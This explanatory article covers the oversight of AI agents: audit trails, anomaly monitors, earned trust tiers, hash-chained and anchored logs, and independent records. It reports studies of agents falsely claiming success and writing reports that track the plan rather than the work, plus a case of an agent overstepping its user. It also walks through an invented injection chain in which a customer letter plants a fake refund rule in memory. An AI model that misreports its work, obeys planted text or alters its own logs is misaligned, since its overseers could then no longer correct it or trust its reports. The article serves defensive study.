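# Audit trails, earned trust tiers and anomaly detection in the oversight of AI agents

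## Overseeing an AI agent by watching what it does

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using other software, for example to read files, run commands, send messages or move money. The people who deploy an agent can oversee it by watching what it does. They keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct the agent's actions. They run a monitor over that record, which is any program or second model that raises an alert when it finds an anomaly, meaning behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. They also assign the agent a trust tier, a level of permitted autonomy that it earns through its record and can lose. This approach assumes that an agent that has done nothing bad so far can safely be allowed to do more.

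### The agent, its harness and a single run

A language model by itself only turns an input into an output. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as a system that wraps one or more model calls with external interaction. The harness is the software that does this wrapping. It passes information to the model, carries out its requests and manages its memory. People use "harness" loosely, sometimes for a whole product and sometimes for a test rig. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter test. A harness must have a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

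A tool call is one request by the agent to act outside itself. The model writes the request and the harness executes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division, in which the model does all the reasoning and the harness dispatches the calls and logs every step. This matters for oversight because it determines whether the agent or the harness writes the record. Macedo describes a familiar failure in which an agent hits an obstacle and falsely reports success. An audit trail made of the agent's own accounts would include that false report, while a harness log would show that the call failed or that the agent never made it.

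In an invented example, a company's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. The harness gives the model her message and the refund policy. The model requests the order record, and the harness fetches it. The lamp cost 60 dollars and shipped nine days ago. The model then requests a record of her earlier refunds, and there are none. It requests a payment of 60 dollars to the card on the order, then requests a message telling her about the refund. Those four tool calls make up one run, a single execution of a task from start to finish, and the recorded sequence of steps is the run's trace.

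Now assume that one run in 10,000 is harmful, for example because the agent pays a claim that the policy forbids or sends the money to someone with no right to it. The company should then expect about one harmful run a day, without knowing which of the 10,000 it is. The rate is assumed only for the calculations, and a real company wouldn't know it.

### From record to alert to tier

The harness writes each tool call and its result to the audit trail. A monitor reads the trail and compares each run with a baseline, which describes normal behaviour. For the refund agent, the baseline might be a payment of 20 to 100 dollars to the card on the order, made after the agent checks the order record. If a run pays 900 dollars to a new account without opening any order, the monitor raises an alert. The alert goes to a person, who opens the trace and decides what to do, or it triggers an automatic response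 such as freezing the payment tool. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) calls for both, with mechanisms that detect anomalies from historical patterns, suspend automated actions and hand control to human operators before harm occurs.

Over weeks, the traces form a track record that the company uses to decide how much the agent may do alone. It might begin by letting the agent propose refunds while a clerk makes the payments. After a clean month, it might promote the agent to paying small refunds unaided, then demote it by withdrawing that permission after a bad run. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, describes autonomy as something an agent "earns and can lose". In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a promotion needs a person's recorded authorisation, while a demotion happens automatically. Each promotion also reduces human checking. Once the clerk stops looking at small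 refunds, only the audit trail and the monitor would show that one was wrong.

The loop detects only anomalies, which are not the same as harms. A 900-dollar refund for a sofa that arrived broken is anomalous but harmless. A 60-dollar refund for a lamp the customer never bought does harm, yet it may look like every other run that day. Much of the difficulty of overseeing agents this way comes from that mismatch.

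### Watching, preventing, testing and looking inside

Prevention stops the agent from carrying out an act. A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent's commands cannot affect anything outside. A permission check is ordinary code that refuses certain requests, such as any payment above 200 dollars. If each act needs approval, a clerk must approve a payment before it is made. *False Positives and False Negatives*, a set of teaching notes on security from Brooklyn College, defines detection as finding out whether something undesirable happened, prevention as not allowing it to happen, and response as what people do about the consequences.

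Testing before release gathers evidence from staged tasks, while observation gathers it from real work, but only by letting that work go ahead. Researchers can also read a model's internals, examining the numerical activity inside the network to try to infer what the model is computing. Observation, as the term is used here, covers only the model's output. That includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, since a harness can store it like any other text.

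*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, is a nearly pure example of oversight by observation. A logger records every interaction while the agent works, and scoring begins only after the run ends. A refund company that relied on this alone would learn of a bad payment after the money had gone. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes this post-hoc auditing from real-time monitoring and steering. In real-time monitoring, users can notice a consequential failure during the work, and in steering, they shape the task, the permissions and the working conditions before the agent starts. The report treats all three as necessary but limited.

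Observation and prevention are hard to separate in practice once a monitor can halt a run. In network security, the US standards institute NIST (2007, bulletin reprinted on the mailing list Information Security News) described an intrusion prevention system as software that has all the capabilities of an intrusion detection system and can also try to stop an incident. The two had so much in common that NIST covered them under a single name.

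Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model, the classifier, checks the coding agent's actions before the harness executes them. Reading files and editing files inside the project skip this check, but shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more damage do not. A fast first pass makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags gets a second pass with written reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot sway the classifier towards a bad decision. After a block, the agent may look for a safer route, but three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the model and bring in a human. This system differs from a live monitor because it can block actions, and from a permission check because it relies on the classifier's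 judgement instead of a fixed rule.

How much a monitor can prevent depends on when it checks each step. If the refund company's monitor reads each step after the harness has carried it out, halting the run can prevent only later steps, such as a second payment. To stop the first payment, the monitor has to check each request before the harness executes it, and the agent has to wait for that check.

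### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever its position, a monitor either flags a run or lets it pass, and it can be right or wrong both ways. A true positive is a harmful run that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful run that it misses. A false positive is a harmless run that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless run that it lets pass. Suppose the refund company tries out its monitor on 1,000 recorded runs, having made 100 of them harmful on purpose, and gets these (invented) results:

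| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful (90 of 135, or about 67%).

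The true-positive and false-positive rates each use figures from a single row of the table, so they do not depend on how many harmful runs the company mixed in. Precision uses a column, which includes both harmful and harmless runs, so it depends heavily on the mix. If one run in 10,000 were harmful instead of one in ten, nearly every alert from the same monitor would be false. A precision figure from a test set therefore means little without the share of runs in it that were harmful.

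Engineers often report the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the true-positive rate. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the full classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, the false-negative rate was 17%, so the true-positive rate was 83%. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of those cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second pass greatly reduced false alarms but caused some extra misses. With only 52 cases, a single one moves the false-negative rate by about two percentage points. These figures count actions, whereas the table above counts runs. The two kinds of rate aren't interchangeable, because a run with many tool calls gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake.

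### Between approving everything and approving nothing

The case for watching an agent starts with the problems of the two obvious alternatives, which are approving every action and giving the agent full freedom. If a clerk takes one minute to approve each refund, ten thousand requests a day require about 167 hours of work, or some 21 clerks on eight-hour shifts, which could defeat the purpose of buying the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem in coding, where a user cannot start a large task and walk away if every file write and shell command needs approval. With full freedom, the daily harmful run goes through, and the company hears of it from an accountant or an angry customer, if at all.

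Human approval also seems to be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% is weak evidence by itself. The same post gives better evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

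Anthropic has a product to promote, and its testers worked in a prepared environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer guarding a live database may well do better than 13.6%. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and that decline fits older research on automation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites that research for the finding that people who supervise a competent automated system tend to become slow and disengaged. It therefore gives a deployment credit for human approval only when the approval log shows that the approvals are substantive, not merely because a setting requires them.

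Observation is a middle option, in which the agent works without interruption and people review only the few runs that a monitor picks out. This becomes more attractive as agents work alone for longer. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that the longest stretches of autonomous work had grown in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. It concluded that effective oversight would need new infrastructure for monitoring agents after deployment.

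One can object that a company should build an agent that cannot do harm instead of watching one that can. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, answer that relying on constraints alone assumes people can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they cannot predict. This seems right, but it somewhat overstates what monitors can do. A monitor that applies a fixed list of forbidden acts will miss the same unforeseen failures as a permission check with the same list. The argument works only for monitors that can detect behaviour nobody thought to describe, and even then the failure may be over before anyone reads the alert. Prevention still comes first for acts that people cannot undo, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand. Srikumar and Nguyen also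 concede that the means to monitor agents at scale are not yet mature, and they advise companies to watch their riskiest deployments most closely.

Expectations for auditing AI agents have moved ahead of the means to meet them. In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international exchange on AI safety, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and academics, worked on the resulting consensus. Its companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles. An agent's decisions and actions must stay "reconstructible and verifiable" for people with the authority to check them, "throughout and after execution". A log file alone is not enough, because "throughout" means that a reviewer must be able to follow a run before it ends, and "verifiable" calls for a tamper-evident record, so that later changes can be detected. Whether a reviewer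 can *understand* the decisions comes under a separate principle, legibility, so a complete log that nobody can understand could meet the auditability principle but fail the legibility one. The consensus is not binding, but a refund company that took auditability seriously would let an auditor pick any of yesterday's 10,000 runs and establish which order the agent opened, what it paid and to whom, without relying on the agent's own account.

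## What an audit trail has to record

Whether an audit trail is complete depends on the question. A record is complete for a question if it lets a third party answer that question. For example, an auditor who picks one of yesterday's 10,000 refund runs may want to know which card received the money, whether a clerk approved the payment, or why the agent believed the lamp was broken. The same log might be enough to answer the first question but not the last.

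### Complete for which question?

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work this out for rules that a program can check. Checking a rule against a record can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the matter undecidable. Suppose the company requires a clerk's approval for any refund above 200 dollars, and the agent has paid 900 dollars for a broken sofa. If the harness never logs approvals, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events the harness logs. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable whenever it depends on a field that all the relevant entries lack, though they admit that the proof isn't deep. A company therefore has to decide what it will want to ask before it decides what to log, because it can't add a missing field to the records of past runs.

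An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. They call such an action covered but not recoverable. In another of their examples, the log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt and that a person approved a second with different wording. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the policy.

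Gaps are ambiguous too. A missing approval may mean that nobody approved the payment or that the harness doesn't log approvals. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might solve. The refund company could have its harness write "no approval required" for small payments, so that a missing entry would always indicate a fault.

Existing logs often lack this information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed existing agent traces through a monitor that checked rules about sequences of events. The traces rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. The monitor caught most attack chains, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because this information was missing.

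### Debugging logs and agents' own reports

An audit trail has to serve someone who did not build the system and may not trust the people who did. Developers write a debugging log for themselves, so they record whatever helps them find a fault and can delete it once they have fixed the fault. The definition in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the trail to link technical decisions to the people accountable for them, including their approvals and waivers. By this definition, the refund company's trail should contain both the agent's payments and the manager's decision in March to raise the agent's limit from 50 to 100 dollars, with her reasons. A debugging log would rarely contain that decision, because the decision isn't a software event.

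Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that a reviewer who can see every event still has to work out which ones support a given conclusion. Adding detail to a debugging log doesn't solve this problem. Their system groups the events into a graph that connects each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. They demonstrate it on examples from data analysis and coding, so we don't know how much time it would save a working auditor.

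The agent's final report is the account people are most likely to read, but it leaves out most of the run. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with harness logs across 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. Another model, given only the report and asked to list the types of action taken, recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

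A summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless, so low coverage isn't a sign of dishonesty. Two other results are more troubling for oversight. Reports were equally complete whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader can't treat an incomplete report as a warning. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it did. All the sessions involved coding, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison in a field like customer service.

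### Five layers at which to record a run

A company can record a run at several layers, from the text the model writes to the payment provider's ledger.

| Layer | What a record made there captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model text | The agent's plan, stated reasons and final report | Whatever the agent leaves out or gets wrong |
| Harness | Each tool call, its arguments and the result that came back | What a program does after the agent starts it, and what an outside service does after it replies |
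| Operating system | Files, running programs and network connections on the machine | The purpose of an action, and anything that happens on other machines |
| Network | The destination, time and size of each exchange, and its content if the company can decrypt it | Actions that stay on the machine, and their purpose |
| Outside service | The request as it arrived and what the service did with it | Why the agent made the request, and what it did beforehand |

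The harness log is the natural basis for an audit trail, but it records only the agent's tool calls. If a coding agent runs a script, the harness logs one command, even though the script may open a hundred files and contact three servers. *AgentSight* (2025) notes that tools tracing the application capture the agent's intent but miss the actions of separate programs, while tools tracing the operating system capture those actions but not the intent, so they can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

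AgentSight's software joins the two kinds of record after the fact by checking which program started which, how close together events happened and whether their arguments match. *AgentLoupe* (2026) argues that this matching can lose the connection between an action and the model output that caused it. Its alternative runs inside the core of the operating system, where it recognises each exchange with a model and generates an identifier to link that exchange to the actions that follow.

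How much each layer matters depends on the agent. The refund agent's tools are all requests to other systems, so tracing its operating system would add little. The payment provider's ledger is the best evidence that money moved. Tracing the operating system matters much more for a coding agent that can run any command.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, with a shared trace identifier that lets an auditor join them. The service logs the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports about it. They argue that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful but is not, by itself, strong enough evidence to bind the agent in front of a third party. They acknowledge that their design fails if the service refuses to record what happened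 or if all the operators collude.

### Comparing claims with effects

Keeping several records helps only if someone compares them. Suppose the refund agent tells the customer that her 60 dollars are on the way, and the harness log shows that the payment tool returned "accepted". But the provider's ledger shows that the payment bounced the next morning because the card had expired. An auditor who read only the message and the harness log would count this run as a success.

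Experiments on coding agents have found many such gaps. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents that build or modify other agents. One part of the test compared the modified agents' claims with logs of their effects, the state of the system and the files they produced. Of 33 runs that delivered an agent, 13 contained at least one contradiction. Each run covered several test cases, so the share of false claims was lower than 13 in 33. The other parts checked the coding agents' own final reports. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An auditor with little time should therefore start with the claims of success.

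A report can also mislead when every action it mentions is real. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the agent in such cases has usually done something real but claims a broader outcome than that action supports. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, then filtered the output down to a line stating that the program had checked 236 files in 144 milliseconds. That line is evidence that the check ran, but not that the files passed.

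It's harder to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. That percentage is a share of the misalignment episodes, not of all sessions.

With 10,000 runs a day, the refund company would want a program to make these comparisons. Matching the amount in the agent's message with the amount in the provider's ledger is easy. Other comparisons require judgement, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a language model unreliable at those. When they checked its verdicts on 99 claims by hand, the model had accepted 66 as supported by the log, while the human reader accepted 36. The researchers then declined to draw any conclusion from the model's verdicts. A company that used a similar model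 without such a check would probably overestimate how truthful its agents are.

### A proposed format for the record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent records. It is an individual Internet-Draft, submitted by its author to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. An individual draft is a proposal, not an adopted standard. It lapses after six months at most, and the IETF's rules allow people to cite it only as work in progress. The latest version, dated 19 August 2026, gives its intended status as "Standards Track", but that is the author's aim. The IETF's tracker listed the first version under no publication stream.

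The IETF has also been slow to take up the wider subject. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a meeting session to form a working group, arguing that existing logs don't link a user's intent, the delegation of authority and the resulting action across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026.

In Sharif's format, each event becomes one record with twelve mandatory fields and up to fifteen optional ones. For the lamp refund, the record of the payment might look like this, with invented values and shortened identifiers:

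```json
{
  "record_id": "7b2f4c1e-...",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T14:12:08.412Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:refunds.shop.example",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "session_id": "c04d8e6a-...",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "pay_refund",
    "parameters_hash": "4e1b90c7...",
    "authorization_record_id": "e91c35d0-..."
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",
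  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "e91c35d0-...",
  "prev_hash": "a83f6b12...",
  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:refunds.shop.example",
  "model_id": "example-model-2026-09-01",
  "cost_estimate": { "amount": 60.00, "currency": "USD" }
}
```

The agent's identity consists of a lasting identifier and its software version. The session identifier links all the records of one run. In this case, the recording component is a gateway between the agent and the payment provider. The format allows an agent with a weakly verified identity to write its own records, but recommends an independent recorder for other agents.

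The action type is one of seven classes: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation to another agent, escalation to a human, error, or lifecycle event, such as the start of a session. The action detail depends on the class. For a tool call, it must include the tool's name and a hash of the parameters, which is a short fingerprint computed from them. The same parameters always give the same hash, but nobody can read the parameters back out of it.

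For privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record, so an auditor can't learn from this entry which card received the money. The company has to keep the payment request in a separate store so that the auditor can check it against the hash. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the source of the auditability principle described earlier, asks developers to log much more, including inputs, parameters, outputs, and reasoning traces that cover rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. A company could follow both documents only if it maintains the separate store.

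The outcome can be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated, and its meaning depends on the record's phase. "Success" means that the agent had permission to go ahead if the record was made before execution, and that the action completed if it was made afterwards. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record before any movement of money and expects another afterwards. Even two records may not be enough to verify the outcome. Sharif's worked example, a 500-pound transfer, doesn't record the payment service's response, so the only evidence of "success" is the recorder's own report.

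The trust level, which runs from L0 to L4, describes how well the parties have verified the agent's identity. At L0 the agent has no cryptographic identity, and at L2 an outside authority has vouched for it. This is different from a trust tier, since an agent could have a thoroughly verified identity and still need a clerk's approval for every refund. Sharif blurs this distinction by stating elsewhere in the draft that trust levels document the degree of autonomous operation. A company that uses tiers would have to add its own field for the agent's current tier.

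The last two mandatory fields hold the previous record's identifier and its hash. The hash makes later changes detectable. "Parent" in the field name means the preceding record, not a parent agent.

Recording all this takes little storage, so cost is a poor reason to leave fields out. Sharif estimates 10 to 20 megabytes for 10,000 records. If a refund run produced a dozen records, the agent's 10,000 daily runs would need about 120 to 240 megabytes.

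### Where information changes hands

A record of each tool call can still omit the cause of a failure, because between calls the harness controls what enters the model's context, what is removed from it and what carries over to the next run. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness also write a record at "audit points", the places where information moves between the model's context, the history of the run, long-term memory and the outside world.

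For each input the agent reads, the harness should log the source, the tool call that fetched it, a hash of the content and a label for how far to trust it. A customer's letter and the company's refund policy both reach the model as text, and the model may treat a sentence in the letter as an instruction. The harness should also log which rule files and memories it loaded, so that an auditor can reconstruct the model's full input.

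A long run may contain more text than the model can take in, so the harness replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. The harness should therefore log which constraints and identifiers, such as order numbers, were present before and after compaction, and keep a pointer to the full transcript. A simple program can check whether an order number survived, but checking whether a reworded constraint still forbids refunds to a new card takes a second model, and the log should include that model's instructions and answer.

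Memory creates a similar problem over a longer period. When the agent saves a note for future runs, the harness should log who wrote it, what it came from and how much authority that source had. Systems that merge old notes tend to lose this information. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a merged note kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A customer's assertion could then come to look like company policy. For a merged note, the harness should also log which notes it replaces.

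When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the harness should log the task, the information and permissions passed with it, and the result. A program can then check that the sub-agent never had more permissions than the agent that called it. For each action, the harness should log the approval behind it and how often the agent has already used that approval, since an agent that retries a step may use one approval several times. If staff restore the system to an earlier state, the harness should log what they restored and which effects, such as a payment, had already taken place.

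### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia use a chain of five events to show why these records belong together. Their chain begins with a web page. An invented version for the refund agent might run as follows:

1. The agent reads a long letter from a customer. One sentence in it looks like store policy and states that this customer's refunds need no order check.
2. The letter fills the context, so the harness writes a summary of the earlier material. The summary omits a manager's instruction to take refund rules only from the policy file.
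3. The agent saves the sentence from the letter to long-term memory as a rule.
4. A week later, a new run loads the rule and pays 400 dollars without opening an order.
5. Staff notice, and the harness restores the agent's files and conversation to an earlier state. The server that runs the model still holds intermediate results computed from the deleted text, and these can affect the next decision.

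In a log of tool calls, the 400-dollar payment would look like a sudden error with no cause. Records at the audit points let an auditor work backwards from the payment. Its record points to the note that the run loaded from memory, and the note's record points to the letter, which is labeled untrusted. The compaction record shows that the manager's instruction was present before the summary and missing after it. The record of the restoration shows that nobody cleared the model server's stored results.

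Other researchers have measured several of these links separately. In one study of restored systems, leftover results on the server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Shah and Kathrotia concede that no benchmark has yet tested the whole chain.

The researchers tested their records on 240 staged runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault from one of six families. With a log of tool calls alone, they located the step that caused the fault in 16.7% of the faulty runs. With the full set of records, they located it in 98.3%. When they removed the fields that link each piece of information to its source, the full set's success rate fell to 48.3%. However, they designed both the records and the test, and the faults were of kinds that the records were built to capture. A working refund agent would also fail in ways that nobody had planned for, and the success rate for those failures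 would probably be far below 98.3%.

### Who acted, and on whose authority

An audit trail has to record what was done and whose action it was. For an agent, the second part means recording the model version that made the decision, the user whose authority the agent was using, and the agent, if any, that gave it the task.

Sharif's format requires the version of the agent's software but makes the model's identifier optional. If the company switches to a new model on Wednesday and leaves its own software unchanged, records without the identifier will look the same before and after the switch, so nobody will be able to tie a rise in bad refunds to the new model.

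The format also has no field for the user whom the agent serves. Kühlewind and Birkholz add a field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts and a list of everyone who passed the authority along. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the user can't find out which of the three agents was at fault, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund. Authority can also change during a run, for example when a clerk approves a larger payment. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore give each change its own record, so that an auditor can reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

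When an agent delegates work to sub-agents, the audit trail has to record each handoff. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows agent B calling an outside service but omits that agent A gave B the task. An auditor who read it would blame B for carrying out A's request. Sharif's format includes a delegation record that names the receiving agent. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets its own session, and the original session contains a reference to it. When the agents belong to different companies, the *2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates them responsible for keeping those references consistent. The links also help auditors detect harm that is visible only when they read several agents' trails together.

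Shared accounts can prevent a company from telling who took an action, even when it logs everything else. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, agents often work through shared service accounts or borrowed user tokens, the digital credentials that let software act as a particular person. Suppose the refund agent, a second agent that handles exchanges and three clerks all use one login at the payment provider. The provider's ledger shows that this login sent 400 dollars to a new card, but any of the five could have sent it. The company then has to rely on its own harness log to identify the sender, and it can't use the ledger to check whether that log is correct.

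A borrowed token does more damage, because the record then identifies the wrong party instead of no one. If the agent pays with a clerk's token, the ledger shows the clerk as the payer, though the clerk may have had no part in the payment. To prevent this, the company can give each agent its own credentials and require every payment request to identify both the agent and the person it acts for. Even then, the trail shows only which component did what and with whose permission. As Shah and Kathrotia note, legal responsibility is a separate matter, and a court could still hold the company liable for a payment that no employee knew about.

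## Whether the record can be trusted, kept and read

An audit trail can settle a dispute over a refund only if both sides have reason to believe it. Someone may change the record after the harness writes it, or the harness may write something false or leave something out. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. Engineers have good tools for protecting integrity, but those tools can't establish whether the record is true, that is, whether it matches what happened.

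### An unaltered record can still be false

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference. They added a hash chain, a standard protection against later changes, to the log of aider, a coding agent. Then they made the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 records passed the integrity check, which was the correct result because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

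Records also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies missing from 19 of the harness's 28 records in one set of runs. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, so the fault may be rare elsewhere, but a reader couldn't tell from a record whether it was misleading.

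### How a hash chain works

A hash chain ties each entry in a log to the one before it. Suppose the refund agent makes three payments. The harness joins a fixed starting value to the first entry and hashes the two together. It joins that hash to the second entry and hashes again, then does the same for the third. In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".

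The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Hash when written | Hash after someone changes 60 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 60 dollars for a lamp | a83f | 19c2 |
| 2. Pay 25 dollars for a mug | 5d07 | e4b8 |
| 3. Pay 40 dollars for a kettle | c61a | 70f5 |

Changing the lamp payment changes the first hash. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the second and third change too, even though the mug and kettle entries are the same. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 19c2 where the log has a83f, so she knows that someone altered the record. If she wrote down c61a on the day, she can check all three entries against that single hash, and one hash would also be enough for three million entries, but she can't recover the original amount from it.

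### What the chain misses

If someone deletes the kettle payment, the lamp and mug payments still form a valid chain. The hash function is also public, so anyone who can write to the log can change the lamp payment and recompute everything after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, has this weakness. If a privileged user rewrites its whole log, an auditor can detect the change only by comparing the log with a hash stored elsewhere. The chain also doesn't help if the harness never logged a payment.

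Digital signatures prevent anyone without the private key, such as a clerk, from rebuilding the chain after changing an entry. The harness signs each hash with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company can still rebuild the chain because it holds the private key, and so can an attacker who takes over the machine that stores it. Signatures also don't reveal that the last entries were deleted, since the signatures on the remaining entries stay valid.

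The company can make its own tampering detectable by anchoring the record, which means giving the latest hash to someone outside its control. If it sends c61a to an auditor at six o'clock and deletes the kettle payment at seven, the record will no longer match the auditor's hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to anchor a hash, including timestamping services, public append-only logs and blockchains. It also warns that an auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator runs the append-only log. Anchoring protects only earlier entries, so the company could change a payment logged at five past six without detection until the next anchor.

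The location of the log matters most for agents with broad powers. A coding agent that can run any command might edit or delete a log on its own machine, by accident or otherwise. The harness can prevent this by sending each entry directly to another machine, or to write-once storage, where entries can't be changed for a set period. The refund agent can't run commands, so it poses less risk to its log than the company's staff do.

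### Why no seal can show that a log is complete

On two hypothetical Mondays, the refund agent makes the same logged payments, all within policy. On the second, it also sends 400 dollars to a new card, and the harness doesn't log that payment. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, signatures and anchors, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same result for both days. If it clears the first Monday, it also wrongly clears the second.

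Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this. If the audited party could have left out a violation without changing any independent record, no reliable rule can confirm that every action complied, even if the party signs and anchors its own entries. The proof is simple and assumes that the independent records are accurate, which an auditor would have to establish separately.

A single exception disproves such a claim. If the company states that a clerk approves every refund above 200 dollars, one 900-dollar refund without an approval contradicts it, provided the approval log is complete and the agent doesn't write it. In Zhao's invented example, a law firm's agent sent an email that, under the firm's policy, needed approval from the server that issues permissions. The agent's own chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server had no approval for it, so the email broke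 the policy.

In the same example, the agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, while the firm's mail gateway shows four. The log passes every integrity check. Zhao doesn't conclude that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account.

The remedy is to have a component outside the agent's control keep its own record of every action of a given kind, as the payment provider's ledger does for refunds. A refund that appears in the ledger but not in the harness log suggests that the log omitted it, while one that appears only in the log either failed or never happened.

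Dai and colleagues kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. They set the rules for comparing the two records before the test records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. On an earlier set of 115 pairs of clean and altered records, people without access to the second record detected 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. One AI model detected 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. The researchers made the alterations themselves and used only coding tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to refunds. Still, the difference between the methods is large enough to suggest that a company should pay for a second record before paying for more careful readers.

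Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that by default kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. AI models did the reading, and no person rechecked this particular finding, though a second vendor's model also found none. If a company rents its model, the provider may already keep a second record. In one set of runs, the provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' ledger exactly. The company would still have to get the provider to release those copies, which would show what the model requested but not whether a payment was made.

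### Agent Flight Recorder

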